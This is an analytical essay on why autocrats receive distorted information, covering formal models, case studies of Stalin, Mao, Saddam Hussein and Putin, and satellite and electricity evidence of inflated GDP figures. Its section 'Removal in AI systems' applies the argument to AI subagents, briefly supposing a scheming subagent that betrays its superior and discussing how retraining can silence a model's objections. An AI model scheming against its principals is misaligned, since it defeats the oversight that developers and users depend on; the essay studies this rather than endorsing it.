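Egorov and Sonin say that a frightened ruler who chooses a less competent adviser makes a fatal mistake more likely. Their formulas imply the opposite for any single struggle. The ruler accepts a less competent adviser in order to fall less often, so higher stakes can't lead her to choose one under whom she would fall more often. In the example, as her stakes rise from 4 to 6.7, her chance of falling drops from 6.1 percent to 5.7 percent, while false alarms rise from 4.9 percent to 6.3 percent.

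Egorov and Sonin argue that advisers chosen for loyalty will also judge badly when the ruler's survival isn't directly at stake and betrayal isn't an option. They need this argument to explain disastrous wars, because a false alarm makes a ruler too cautious, which doesn't readily explain invading a neighbouring country. They attribute the disasters they cite to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, not to treason. The argument seems plausible, since an adviser who misjudges the opposition may misjudge a foreign army too. But the model doesn't include such decisions, so the link between the loyalty-competence trade-off and disastrous wars rests on an extra assumption.

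The model also applies only when advice is worth having. The cost of the safe course, divided by the ruler's stakes, has to be less than *q*. Otherwise, a ruler without advice would do better to take her chances every time. It also has to be more than the chance that she is in danger after her adviser has said that all is well. Otherwise, she can't trust his reassurance enough to act on it, and does better to play safe every time. In the example, her stakes have to lie between 3.3 and about 12. A ruler with stakes above that range would ignore all advice and guard the palace permanently, rather than hire a still duller adviser.

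Egorov and Sonin make several other simplifying assumptions. The ruler knows exactly how competent each candidate is. Competence is unrelated to sympathy for the opposition, though they note that the effect would be stronger if more competent people were also more sympathetic to it. Each adviser serves for a single period, so the model has no dismissals as such, and a ruler whose stakes have risen appoints someone less competent next time. A reputation is either good or bad, which they admit is a shortcut.

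If the ruler appoints two advisers instead of one, a would-be traitor has to worry that the other will warn her anyway. Each adviser therefore demands a higher price for lying, so the ruler can appoint cleverer people. Even with two advisers, higher stakes push her towards duller ones.

Not every ruler fits the pattern. Egorov and Sonin mention the competent reformers whom Francisco Franco appointed in Spain in the late 1950s, after about two decades in power, though they point out that repression had fallen drastically beforehand. Competence also depends on the job. Their model predicts a more competent adviser when the safe course requires a greater sacrifice, because false alarms then do more harm. Sonin made a similar point in The Moscow Times, where he wrote that Russian ministers' responsibilities limit how incompetent they can be, unlike those of members of parliament.

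Zakharov (2016) explains the trade-off differently. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the ruler's chance of survival. The subordinate also has a second task, such as running economic policy.

### A ruler can be badly informed and secure

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler accepts worse information because it makes her safer. Wintrobe, in his account of the dictator's dilemma, argues the opposite, that losing information makes a repressive ruler less safe. Gehlbach and colleagues tested the logic of that claim in a 2025 American Journal of Political Science paper, using a model of a ruler, an opposition and a frightened public.

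The ruler is popular with probability *p*. If she is popular, the public shows support. If she isn't, the public may show support anyway out of fear, and *q* now stands for the chance of that happening. The more repressive the regime, the higher *q* is. By Bayes' rule, when the ruler sees a cheering crowd, the probability that she really is popular is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)q]

Suppose *p*, the probability that a ruler is popular, is 0.4 before she hears the crowd. If crowds would cheer an unpopular ruler 10 percent of the time, cheering raises that probability to 0.87. If they would cheer an unpopular ruler 80 percent of the time, cheering raises it to only 0.45.

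This is the loss of information that Wintrobe described. Whether it makes the ruler less secure also depends on the opposition, which sees the same crowd and has the same doubts about it, and on the ruler's ability to mobilise her security forces before anyone moves against her. Mobilising them gets cheaper as the regime becomes more repressive, because she is already paying them.

Say that power is worth 1 to either side and that a challenge costs the opposition 0.3. It will challenge an unprotected ruler if it thinks she is more than 30 percent likely to be unpopular. The effect of a cheering crowd then depends on how repressive the regime is:

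- In a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, the opposition is 87 percent sure that she is popular and doesn't challenge. She is safe without doing anything.
- In a moderately repressive regime, where *q* is 0.5, both sides put the probability at 57 percent and the opposition will challenge. If mobilising costs the ruler half of what power is worth, she does slightly better by trusting the crowd and hoping. She then loses power 43 percent of the time.
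- In a very repressive regime, where *q* is 0.8, both sides put the probability at 45 percent. If mobilising now costs her only 0.2, she mobilises every time and always survives.

The ruler of a very repressive regime knows the least about her subjects but is perfectly secure. She doesn't need to know who hates her, because she prepares as if everyone did. She may be paying for protection she doesn't need, but she can afford it. Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds for moderately repressive regimes, where the public is too frightened to be honest but constant force is still too expensive.

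In that middle range, the ruler's problem is largely that the opposition doesn't believe the cheering. Gehlbach and colleagues show that she can reduce the danger by holding an election that she might lose. In the moderately repressive regime, her best election is one that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular ruler wins 57 percent of the time. Victory is then just convincing enough to deter the opposition, and her chance of losing power drops from 43 percent to 18 percent. But when a strong repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build, a ruler who can manage elections may choose to repress more than one who can't.

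The model assumes that the security forces obey and always succeed. If General Vlad's testimony is true, Ceauşescu couldn't count on that, since the head of his secret police had proposed arresting him. A ruler who uses force to make up for her ignorance of the public depends heavily on the people who command it, and these are the subordinates whose betrayal the ruler fears in Egorov and Sonin's model. Repression can protect her from a public she doesn't understand, but it gives her more reason to choose loyal, less competent people to run the security forces.

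They also suggest that the information problem won't reliably correct itself. A dictatorship that ruins its own information may last for decades, while its subjects suffer most of the harm.

### Removal in AI systems

An AI subordinate that raises objections can lose its place even if no one fears betrayal. A developer can retrain the model to object less or replace it with a different version. An orchestrator can stop assigning work to a subagent whose reports it rejects.

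In Egorov and Sonin's model, a well-informed adviser uses what he knows against his superior, and the superior chooses her advisers for something other than the accuracy of their reports. That way of choosing advisers carries over to AI. Betrayal requires a subagent that would gain from its superior's failure, and one that stops running when its task is done has no new regime to join. If a model were scheming, as Rauba and colleagues fear some might, betrayal would carry over too, and the most capable subagents could be the most dangerous ones to rely on.

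When betrayal is not a risk, competence alone does not get an adviser removed. Suppose an orchestrator has to answer yes-or-no questions and its own first guess is right 80 percent of the time. A subagent that works independently will disagree with it on 32 percent of questions if the subagent is also right 80 percent of the time, but on only 23 percent if the subagent is right 95 percent of the time. An orchestrator that drops whichever of these two subagents disagrees more often will keep the better one. But if a third subagent simply repeats the orchestrator's guess, it never disagrees and so outlasts both of the others. The orchestrator is then left with answers that are right 80 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

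Human advisers can also lose their posts even when no one doubts their loyalty. Putkaradze expects a ruler to dismiss a minister who suddenly becomes honest, because the honesty looks like incompetence.

Replacing a subagent may not change much if the same underlying model plays every role, because the replacement will have the same tendencies. But the orchestrator can also repeat a task until it gets the result it expected. Suppose each attempt has an 80 percent chance of reporting a fault in some software, and the orchestrator accepts the first report that finds none. After five attempts, there is a 67 percent chance that it has received such a report. That report is misleading even though every subagent was honest, because the orchestrator selected it for finding no fault.

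Retraining has wider effects, since it can change how every copy of a model behaves. Some ministers who survive a purge still disagree in private and may speak up under the next ruler, but a model that has learned not to object may have no private disagreement left to voice. Unless the developer compares it with the older version, nobody may notice the change. Removal doesn't frighten the remaining subagents, though, because a subagent that never hears about a discarded report can't react to it, as ministers might by slanting their next report after seeing a colleague go to prison.

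Removing a subagent that objects can also be right. Egorov and Sonin's ruler has good reason to avoid an adviser whose false alarms keep costing her money, and a developer has good reason to remove a subagent that keeps warning about faults that aren't there. But the developer can't tell from the number of objections whether a subagent is well-informed or too quick to raise alarms, and would have to check a sample of its warnings to find out.

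## Archives and testimony: four rulers and what they were told

A ruler can act on false beliefs because nobody told him the truth, because somebody softened it, or because he heard it and rejected it. Models of flattery and betrayal explain why subordinates withhold or soften the truth. They explain much less about why a ruler hears it and doesn't believe it, which is mostly what happened to Joseph Stalin in 1941.

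### Stalin before June 1941

By the time Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, Stalin had killed many of the people whose job was to warn him. Semyon Uritsky, Alexander Nikonov and Semyon Gendin each ran Soviet military intelligence for part of 1937 or 1938, and by February 1939 the state had executed all three. The army discharged about 35,000 officers in the purges of those years, and the police arrested thousands.

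Foreign intelligence, a separate service under the secret police, suffered in the same way. Pavel Fitin, its wartime chief, described this in his 1970 memoirs, published in English as Fitin (2015), *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow recalled almost all the service's station chiefs from abroad, and many of them fell victim to repression. The party drafted about 800 educated Communists, including Fitin, and gave them six months' training. He joined the service in October 1938 and was running it by May 1939. Many of his officers spoke foreign languages poorly and had little experience abroad.

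The purges did great harm, but they didn't leave Stalin without informants. The rebuilt service soon had about 40 stations and more than 200 officers abroad, and sources inside the German government. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings from all quarters in 1940 and 1941.

On 17 June, Stalin summoned Fitin and his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, to discuss a report from Berlin that Germany was about to attack. Three days earlier, the Soviet news agency had announced that Germany was keeping to its non-aggression pact. Fitin knew that displeasing Stalin could put him in "quite an unenviable position". Stalin asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin replied that he was an anti-fascist German in the Air Ministry, and that there was no reason to doubt him. Stalin said "Disinformation!" and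 dismissed them. Fitin and Merkulov cabled Berlin for confirmation, but the invasion began before they got an answer.

If this is accurate, a frightened subordinate told a murderous ruler to his face what he didn't want to hear. But the account is Fitin's own, and it makes him look good. He remembered the Berlin message as giving the date of the attack, 22 June. The telegram's opening words, quoted in a note to the memoirs, contain only a warning that preparations were complete and a strike could come at any time. The historian Kirill Anderson, in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, describes what may be the same report as predicting war on 21 or 22 June, and says Stalin wrote on it, in crude language, that the agent was a "disinformer". Fitin may have misremembered the date as part of the message. A vague warning is easier to dismiss than a precise one, so Stalin looks less foolish if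 the message gave no date.

Some reports did get softened. Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, according to Steury. In July 1940 Stalin replaced him with Filipp Golikov, who suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views. A review of Murphy's book on HistoryNet adds that Golikov dismissed warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation, and that some military intelligence stations in eastern Europe were sending false reports. Golikov prospered under Stalin, and Proskurov was executed by firing squad in October 1941.

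The dates don't show that Stalin had Proskurov shot for his honesty. After his dismissal, Proskurov got a senior post managing bomber pilots. Stalin ordered his arrest in April 1941, but the order lapsed for a time, and on 19 June Proskurov received command of an army's air forces. The police arrested him on 27 June, when events had just proved the warnings right and Stalin was purging the air force. Whatever Stalin's motives, Golikov had reason to be cautious, because when he took the job at least three of his predecessors were dead and another had just lost his post.

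Golikov slanted his reports, but he couldn't keep the warnings from Stalin because Fitin's service reported separately. Stalin had the second source that someone surrounded by flatterers needs, but he dismissed its warnings.

### Why Stalin did not believe the warnings

The warnings Stalin received look clearer now than they did then. The Russian military historian Viktor Gavrilov, in *Канун войны* ("The Eve of War"), asks whether Stalin could have learned from them when, where and with what forces Germany would strike. The reports were roughly right about timing, but the predicted date kept getting later, from 15 or 20 June to some day between the 20th and the 25th, and then to the 21st or 22nd. At the start of June, military intelligence counted 120 to 122 German divisions facing the Soviet Union, which was about right. But the same assessment put 122 to 126 divisions against Britain, so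 Germany seemed not to have chosen between the two.

Stalin was also convinced that Hitler would settle with Britain before turning east, and German deception encouraged him. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the troops in the east are there to escape British bombing. Steury acknowledges that some may doubt the letters are genuine. The Germans also spread a story that they would present an ultimatum before attacking. The story reached Moscow through a double agent and through the two Berlin sources who were otherwise reliable. It suited Stalin's hope of buying time by negotiation.

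Britain had an obvious interest in a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. On 18 April the British ambassador hinted that some people in London might make peace with Hitler. The next day he delivered a letter in which Churchill warned of a German attack. Three weeks later Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain, and London kept silent about why. To Stalin this looked like a plot to provoke Germany by pushing him into mobilising. When a report on 21 June gave the next day as the invasion date, he is said to have written on it that it was an English provocation and that its author should be found and punished. Gavrilov takes this story from a 1990 article by Pyotr Ivashutin, a former head of military intelligence, who had reason to defend his old service.

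A suspicion of this kind can make any number of warnings nearly worthless. Suppose Stalin thought an attack in June was 10 percent likely, and that each warning was twice as likely to arrive if the attack was real. Ten independent warnings would make him 99 percent sure. If he believed that all ten came from one British campaign, they would count as a single warning, and he would be only 18 percent sure. He could calculate correctly and still be misled by a false belief about where the reports came from.

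Stalin's fear of traitors probably made this worse. A warning from a frightened officer ought to carry extra weight, because the officer gains nothing by upsetting his ruler. But Stalin had recently had much of the previous generation of intelligence officers arrested as traitors. If he believed the charges even in part, he had grounds to suspect that their successors were disloyal or that foreigners were deceiving them. On this view, Stalin's distrust, which the purges reflected and perhaps deepened, damaged Soviet intelligence more than the silencing of officers did, because it made honest reports useless. This is a conjecture, since nobody recorded what Stalin privately believed.

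The Soviet leadership then decided to avoid anything that might provoke Hitler. Soviet forces let German reconnaissance aircraft fly deep into Soviet territory. When units in Ukraine took up forward positions, the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, ordered them back and demanded to know who had sent them. The order to prepare for battle reached army commanders in the western border district at about 2:30 a.m. on 22 June.

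Stalin's information about where the Germans would strike was wrong. In October 1940 he told his generals to expect the main blow towards Kiev, because he thought Germany would want Ukraine and the Caucasus. The generals planned to put 120 divisions in the south-west and 76 in the north-west and west. The main blow fell in the west, and Gavrilov writes that the Soviet command didn't finally accept this until the fifth day of the war. Analysts had noted the build-up in Poland early in June, but the observation was overlooked among reports pointing south. The analysts may have leaned towards Stalin's known opinion, as Prendergast's worker would have done, or they may just have misread the evidence, and the surviving reports would look the same either way.

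Steury concludes that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that the fault was his alone. This seems right about the threat of attack but too generous about the intelligence on where the attack would come. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whom Steury cites, sees the Soviet troops on the border as a show of force to deter Hitler while the country rearmed. The gamble had some logic, because the Red Army wasn't ready to fight and a year's delay would have been valuable. Stalin's error was to refuse precautions that would have limited the damage if the gamble failed.

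### Mao and the harvest of 1958

Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise a mostly agrarian China, is closer to the usual story of lying subordinates. In December 1958 the Communist Party's Central Committee announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost double the previous year's 195 million. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million. The official figure today is about 200 million, so nearly all the announced increase was false.

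The false harvest reports began in the villages and counties, where officials competed to announce record yields. Newspapers printed figures that no field could have produced. An official who reported an ordinary harvest implied that his neighbours were lying and looked like a doubter, a year after a national campaign had punished hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists". Mao welcomed the reports. On a visit to a model county in August 1958, he asked what people there would do with all their surplus grain.

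The state then collected grain as if the figures were true. In 1957 it took about a quarter of the harvest. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes and the state took about 67 million, or two-fifths, although it sold some back to the countryside. By most estimates, the famine that followed killed between 15 and 45 million people. Egorov and Sonin write that Mao nearly lost his political pre-eminence because of the disaster.

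The famine had other causes besides false figures. China kept exporting grain while peasants starved, and the state gave cities priority for the grain it collected. Leaders with accurate figures might still have put industry first, though it is hard to believe they would have taken as much grain.

Early in 1959 the provinces were struggling to meet their grain quotas, which could have exposed the inflated harvest figures. A report from Guangdong, in the south, blamed the shortfall on peasants and village officials hiding grain, and Mao endorsed it and had it circulated. The explanation was plausible because some peasants really were hiding grain, and it let officials who had inflated the harvest avoid admitting it. Searches for hidden grain then took food from people who had none to spare.

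Mao tried to get better information. In April 1959 he wrote to officials down to the level of village production teams, urging them to set realistic targets and report what they actually harvested. Three months later, at a party conference in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, did roughly what Mao had asked. He sent Mao a private letter criticising exaggerated reports and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism", and softened the criticism by first praising the Great Leap Forward's achievements. Mao had the letter printed for the delegates and then denounced it. By September Lin Biao had replaced Peng as defence minister, and a campaign against "right opportunists" was spreading down through the party. This gave officials who had begun to report honestly a reason to stop, before the famine reached its worst year.

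Peng commanded respect in the army, had quarrelled with Mao before, and had just returned from a tour of the Soviet bloc, where he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Mao may have removed him as a potential rival rather than as a critic, which would fit the loyalty-competence trade-off better than the explanation that Mao punished him for bringing bad news. Mao's motive hardly mattered to a county official deciding what harvest to report, because the official had seen a marshal fall after complaining about false figures.

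All three failures occurred here. Village officials didn't report the true harvest, Peng softened his account of the damage, and Mao rejected even that account. The announced figures and Peng's letter survive as documents. It is less clear how much of the 1958 figure Mao privately believed, though his letter of April 1959 suggests he believed little of it by then.

### Saddam Hussein in 2003

Unlike historians of most dictatorships, historians of Iraq have the regime's own papers, captured soon after its fall, and senior officials whom they could question. In September 2003 the United States Joint Forces Command asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation working for the American government, to help reconstruct the war as Iraqi leaders had seen it. This became the Iraqi Perspectives Project, whose researchers screened more than 600,000 captured documents for one volume.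 According to *Report Provides Iraqi Leaders' Perspective of War*, from the American military's news service, DVIDS, they also used interviews in Baghdad, hundreds of interrogation transcripts and hundreds of hours of secret recordings.

According to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* (2006), Saddam was so sure that the United States would not accept casualties that he never believed it would invade, and he worried far more about a revolt at home. The regime also divided information so strictly that neither he nor anyone under him had a clear view of the whole. Under such a system, the truth can go unreported even when nobody lies, because a general who isn't allowed to know what the neighbouring division is doing can't report a gap in the line.

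Lying was also common. *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), Asharq Al-Awsat's review of the findings, describes Saddam and his aides watching a great deal of television during the invasion and lying to each other about what was happening. In a discussion published by the Washington Institute, an American think-tank, the historian Amatzia Baram said the captured materials show advisers who believed the key to survival was never to give Saddam bad news. Another speaker there quoted Tariq Aziz, Saddam's former foreign minister, as saying, "It didn't pay to be too popular or smart around Saddam."

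Saddam's one sensible defence against flattering summaries was to insist that his intelligence services send him raw information without analysis. This should have stopped analysts from slanting their conclusions to match his, but it also made him his own analyst, and he badly misread American and Iranian intentions. A ruler who interprets raw intelligence himself avoids his subordinates' distortions, but he can still make his own errors, and he loses the benefit of their knowledge.

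Accurate reports sometimes reached the ruler and made no difference. On 2 April 2003, days before American troops entered Baghdad, Saddam sent word to his commanders that the advance from the south was a deception and that the main attack would come from the west, through Jordan. Raad al-Hamdani, who commanded a Republican Guard corps in the path of the advance, later told American interviewers that he had objected and lost the argument.

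The best-known punishment for frankness under Saddam is that of his health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim. In 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly, Ibrahim reportedly suggested that Saddam step aside for a while to make a ceasefire easier, and Saddam had him executed. The regime said Ibrahim had imported a medicine that killed patients. Whichever explanation is true, Iraqi officials repeated the ceasefire story for the next twenty years.

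The interviews are open to the same distortion this report describes, because many of the generals were prisoners or lived under occupation and were answering questions from the army that controlled their fate. They had good reason to blame Saddam for the defeat and to present themselves as soldiers who had seen it coming. The recordings are better evidence because Saddam's regime made them before anyone knew how the war would end, although the men on them were talking in front of him.

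Some of what Saddam believed was also reasonable. In 1991 the Americans had driven his army out of Kuwait and then stopped, while rebels took control of most Iraqi provinces. A ruler who judged by that experience would guard against an uprising first. The regime also believed that Russia and France would protect their economic interests by blocking United Nations approval for an invasion. The Security Council never approved one, but the Americans invaded anyway.

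### Putin before February 2022

Outsiders must judge what Vladimir Putin knew when he invaded Ukraine from some public footage, claims by foreign governments and journalism that relies heavily on unnamed sources, because there are no captured archives.

On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council whether to recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported the regions' joining Russia, which wasn't the question, and Putin corrected him. Viewers saw him struggle to work out which answer Putin wanted. But this was an edited broadcast of a ceremony, and Naryshkin may have told Putin something quite different in private.

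At the end of March 2022, American officials said, citing declassified intelligence, that Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly his army was performing. This claim concerns reports about a war that had already begun, so it doesn't explain the invasion, although people often cite it as the explanation. The officials published no supporting documents, and their government was arming Ukraine. But American intelligence agencies had predicted the invasion when many independent experts thought Putin was bluffing.

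Egorov and Sonin describe the evidence that faulty intelligence led Putin to invade Ukraine as a mass of anecdotes, and most of the sources they list for it are newspaper and magazine articles. Their evidence about whom he appointed is stronger. He gave senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials. These appointments show that he valued loyalty, but not what those people told him about Ukraine.

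The best-supported failure is again that the ruler rejected what he was told. Egorov and Sonin cite research that Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported the war. The public advice is easy to check. At the end of January 2022 Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, published an open letter opposing an invasion. A few days later Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, wrote in a Russian military newspaper that nobody should expect a quick victory or a welcome from Ukrainians. Khodaryonok was still appearing on state television that May, so a forecast of this kind didn't always end a career. The private advice is harder to confirm. In September 2022 Reuters, citing unnamed people close to the Russian leadership, reported that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had told him as the war began that Kozak had a provisional deal to keep Ukraine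 out of NATO, and that Putin turned it down. The Kremlin denied the report.

Putin may also have wanted the war for reasons that better reports wouldn't have changed. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that the invasion required both an imperial ideology and a personalist regime. In the ideology, Ukraine is an artificial state and Ukrainians and Russians are one people. Sonin compares this to the Soviet premier Vyacheslav Molotov's description of Poland as the "ugly child" of the Versailles treaty in 1939, just after the Soviet Union invaded it. In a personalist regime, power depends on closeness to the leader instead of on institutions. Sonin infers that ideology alone isn't enough, because Britain, France and other countries also lost empires, and most did not try to restore them by force after 1945. Bad government alone isn't enough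 either, because corrupt elites usually want to keep things as they are, and a major war puts their wealth at risk.

Sonin also points out that the analysts who best understood the losses a full-scale war would bring tended to predict that it wouldn't happen, because they assumed Putin had made the same calculation. He may have had false figures for the losses, or he may have had accurate ones and wanted Ukraine enough to accept the losses.

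Ideology can also produce the false figures. Someone who believes that Ukrainians are really Russians will expect little resistance even if nobody flatters him. If Putin believed this, an accurate report that Ukrainians would fight would have seemed as wrong to him as the Berlin telegram seemed to Stalin. Archives could one day show which explanation is right. If intelligence reports predicted a quick collapse, that would suggest that officials shaded them or made an honest error. Reports predicting a long war would suggest that Putin rejected what he was told.

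Putin may also have come to believe his own propaganda. Stoner (2023), in *The Putin Myth*, describes how the regime turned to a story of a great Russia besieged by the West after he returned to the presidency in 2012. The economic growth that had kept him popular was over, and tens of thousands of people had protested against his return. The regime also made open disagreement more dangerous. The story began as a way to hold on to power, but officials, broadcasters and frightened citizens would then have repeated it to Putin as if they believed it. Stoner doesn't claim that Putin came to believe the story, and there is no direct evidence that he did, but Kuran's account of preference falsification would predict something similar.

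### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Stalin, Mao, Saddam and Putin are famous examples because their decisions led to disaster, which makes them poor evidence of how often bad information causes disasters. Suppose that 80 of 100 autocrats live among yes-men and 20 don't, and that one in ten of each group starts a ruinous war. Eight of the ten wars will involve rulers with yes-men, even though the yes-men made no difference. To find out whether yes-men make such wars more likely, a researcher would also need to know how the other 90 rulers were advised, but few historians write books about wars that dictators decided not to start.

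Warnings that came true also stand out in hindsight. Steury criticises Murphy for counting German troop movements in July 1940 as signs of the coming invasion, although they weren't necessarily connected with it. Egorov and Sonin concede that the Argentine junta had some reason to expect a muted British response when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and that one can find arguments of this kind for every disaster on their list. A gamble with a 70 percent chance of success fails three times in ten, and when it does, someone will usually have advised against it.

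Better information may not always have changed a ruler's decision. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said the Soviet Union could start the war with 35,000 tanks. German intelligence had given him poor information. He said that knowing the truth would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway. He had reason to sound resolute in front of an ally, but if he meant it, Germany's largest intelligence failure didn't cause the invasion.

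Francisco Franco is a useful comparison because he listened. By the late 1950s Spain had spent nearly two decades pursuing economic self-sufficiency, a policy Franco believed in, and it was running out of foreign currency. In 1957 he appointed Alberto Ullastres commerce minister and Mariano Navarro Rubio finance minister. They told him in effect that the policy had failed. Franco disliked their remedy, but in 1959 he adopted a plan that devalued the peseta, cut public spending and opened Spain to trade. The economy grew very quickly in the following decade.

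Several of the conditions that usually distort a dictator's information were absent. Nobody could hide the lack of foreign currency for long, because Spain had to pay for its imports and its creditors would notice missed payments. The new ministers were technical experts without an army or a mass following, so their competence wasn't much of a threat to Franco. Repression had also eased by then, so on Egorov and Sonin's theory he had less to fear from losing power. One case can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but it does show that a dictator twenty years in power can appoint people who know more than he does and act on advice he dislikes.

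The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a contrasting case because elected governments launched it. American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Saddam had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything to do with these weapons. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it found that the analysts worked in a climate that discouraged doubts about the accepted view. The agencies' failure resembled a shared mistake more than one caused by fear, and Saddam contributed to it by hinting to Iran that he might still be dangerous.

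The US government also rejected accurate warnings. Egorov and Sonin note that the decision to invade Iraq rested partly on a dramatic underestimate of what civil war and reconstruction would cost, although the military campaign went largely as planned. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called that estimate "wildly off the mark". Shinseki lost the argument and some standing, but he retired on schedule in June and kept his freedom and his pension. Within two years, official inquiries had published much of what the government had known.

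## Data across many regimes: false figures, weak advisers and costly mistakes

Researchers can't observe what ministers tell rulers in a hundred countries, so they study what governments publish. The figure they have studied most is the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

Every government would like its GDP growth figure to be high, and statisticians in a dictatorship may have good reason to fear reporting a low one. The Becker Friedman Institute paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* cites an extreme case in which the Soviet regime executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census after it produced unwelcome results.

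### Growth as seen from space

Places get brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites have recorded that light for decades. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil developed a way to use this light to improve growth figures in countries with poor statistics. Martinez (2022), in the paper the institute was summarising, used the light to look for exaggerated growth figures in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

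Martinez asked how much growth governments report for a given increase in light. If dictatorships report more growth than democracies for the same increase, and nothing else explains the difference, they are probably exaggerating. In a simple plot in Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP*, when a country's light increases by 10 percent, reported GDP rises by about 2.7 percent in free countries and 3.6 percent in countries that are not free, which is a third more. After allowing for many differences between countries, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

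Overstated growth adds up over time. An economy that grows by 4 percent a year becomes 2.2 times as large in 20 years, but if the government reports 5.4 percent each year, it appears 2.9 times as large. Democracies made up five of the 20 fastest-growing countries in Martinez's period according to official figures, and ten after his correction.

The estimate assumes that light and true growth are related in the same way under every kind of regime. They might not be, since an economy that relies on mining, for example, could grow without getting much brighter. Martinez finds that economic structure and level of development don't explain the gap. The better evidence is where and when the gap appears, which differences in street lighting wouldn't explain. He told the Harris School of Public Policy, in a *Q&A* (2022), that autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which other countries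 can check, and concentrate the exaggeration in public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside can check. An earlier draft by Martinez also found a larger gap in years of low growth, when a government has most to hide.

Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that the light data can also mislead, especially in comparisons over time and in small or rural areas, and that most of the satellites were not built for economists. Random errors in the readings make the link between light and GDP growth look weaker than it is. If these errors were larger in democracies, dictatorships would appear to exaggerate their growth even if they didn't, though this wouldn't explain why they seem to exaggerate some parts of GDP and not others.

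Martinez also treats democracies as an honest baseline, which they may not be. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, who also used night lights, found that elected governments over-report growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1 percent comes before a 0.5 percent rise in the share of voters who intend to support the government. If democracies do exaggerate, the 35 percent figure measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

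It is also an average, and a poor guide to any single year. Applied to a year in which a dictatorship's economy shrank by 2 percent, it would mean that the government reported a fall of 2.7 percent, but no government would make a decline look worse than it was.

### Growth figures in Chinese provinces

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these difficulties. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who then ran the Chinese province of Liaoning and later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made". He judged his province's economy by electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so someone has a reason to count these accurately.

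Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, based a test on Li's habit. He took 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009 and subtracted each year's growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. If officials fake figures to win promotion, this gap should widen when promotions are at stake. As predicted, reported GDP growth was about one percentage point higher than expected from electricity use and other factors in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary. In quarterly data the effect was 1 to 1.5 points, enough at the upper end to lift a province from middling growth of 10 percent to outstanding growth of 11.5 percent. The gap then shrank by about 2.5 points in the year after a change, which is consistent with outgoing leaders inflating the figure and their successors preferring a low starting point.

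A departing governor might instead have caused a real boom by spending heavily on something that uses little electricity. Wallace checked the most likely candidates, services and construction, and neither made much difference to the result. But the test only detects extra exaggeration in years of turnover. Good Authority's *China Inflates Its GDP Statistics* points out that the test doesn't show that Chinese figures are biased over the long run.

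### Who believes the figures

None of this shows that a ruler was misinformed. If he orders his statisticians to add a percentage point to the growth rate, he has deceived the public but knows how wrong the figure is. If provincial governors add the point, they may have deceived him. The published figure is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use satellite or electricity data to tell whether the ruler was deceived.

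China's official growth figures during the 2008 financial crisis seem to have understated the slowdown without deceiving the leadership. Electricity production fell steeply, and by the beginning of 2009 it was about 10 percent lower than a year earlier, but reported GDP growth slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. The leadership evidently knew that the economy was in trouble, because it announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan in November 2008.

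China's central government doesn't seem to take provincial figures at face value, since the provinces' GDP totals consistently add up to more than the national figure. Wallace suggests that local officials may inflate their figures partly as a ritual, to show superiors that they understand how the system works. But cutting every province's figure by the same amount corrects only the national total. If two governors both report 11 percent growth and one has made up 2 points of it, Beijing can mark both down to 10 and still promote the wrong one.

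Leaders can also ask people they trust. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) argues that Chinese leaders get economic information through both official and informal channels, and that one can substitute for the other. If so, a ruler may know the truth even when the official figure is false.

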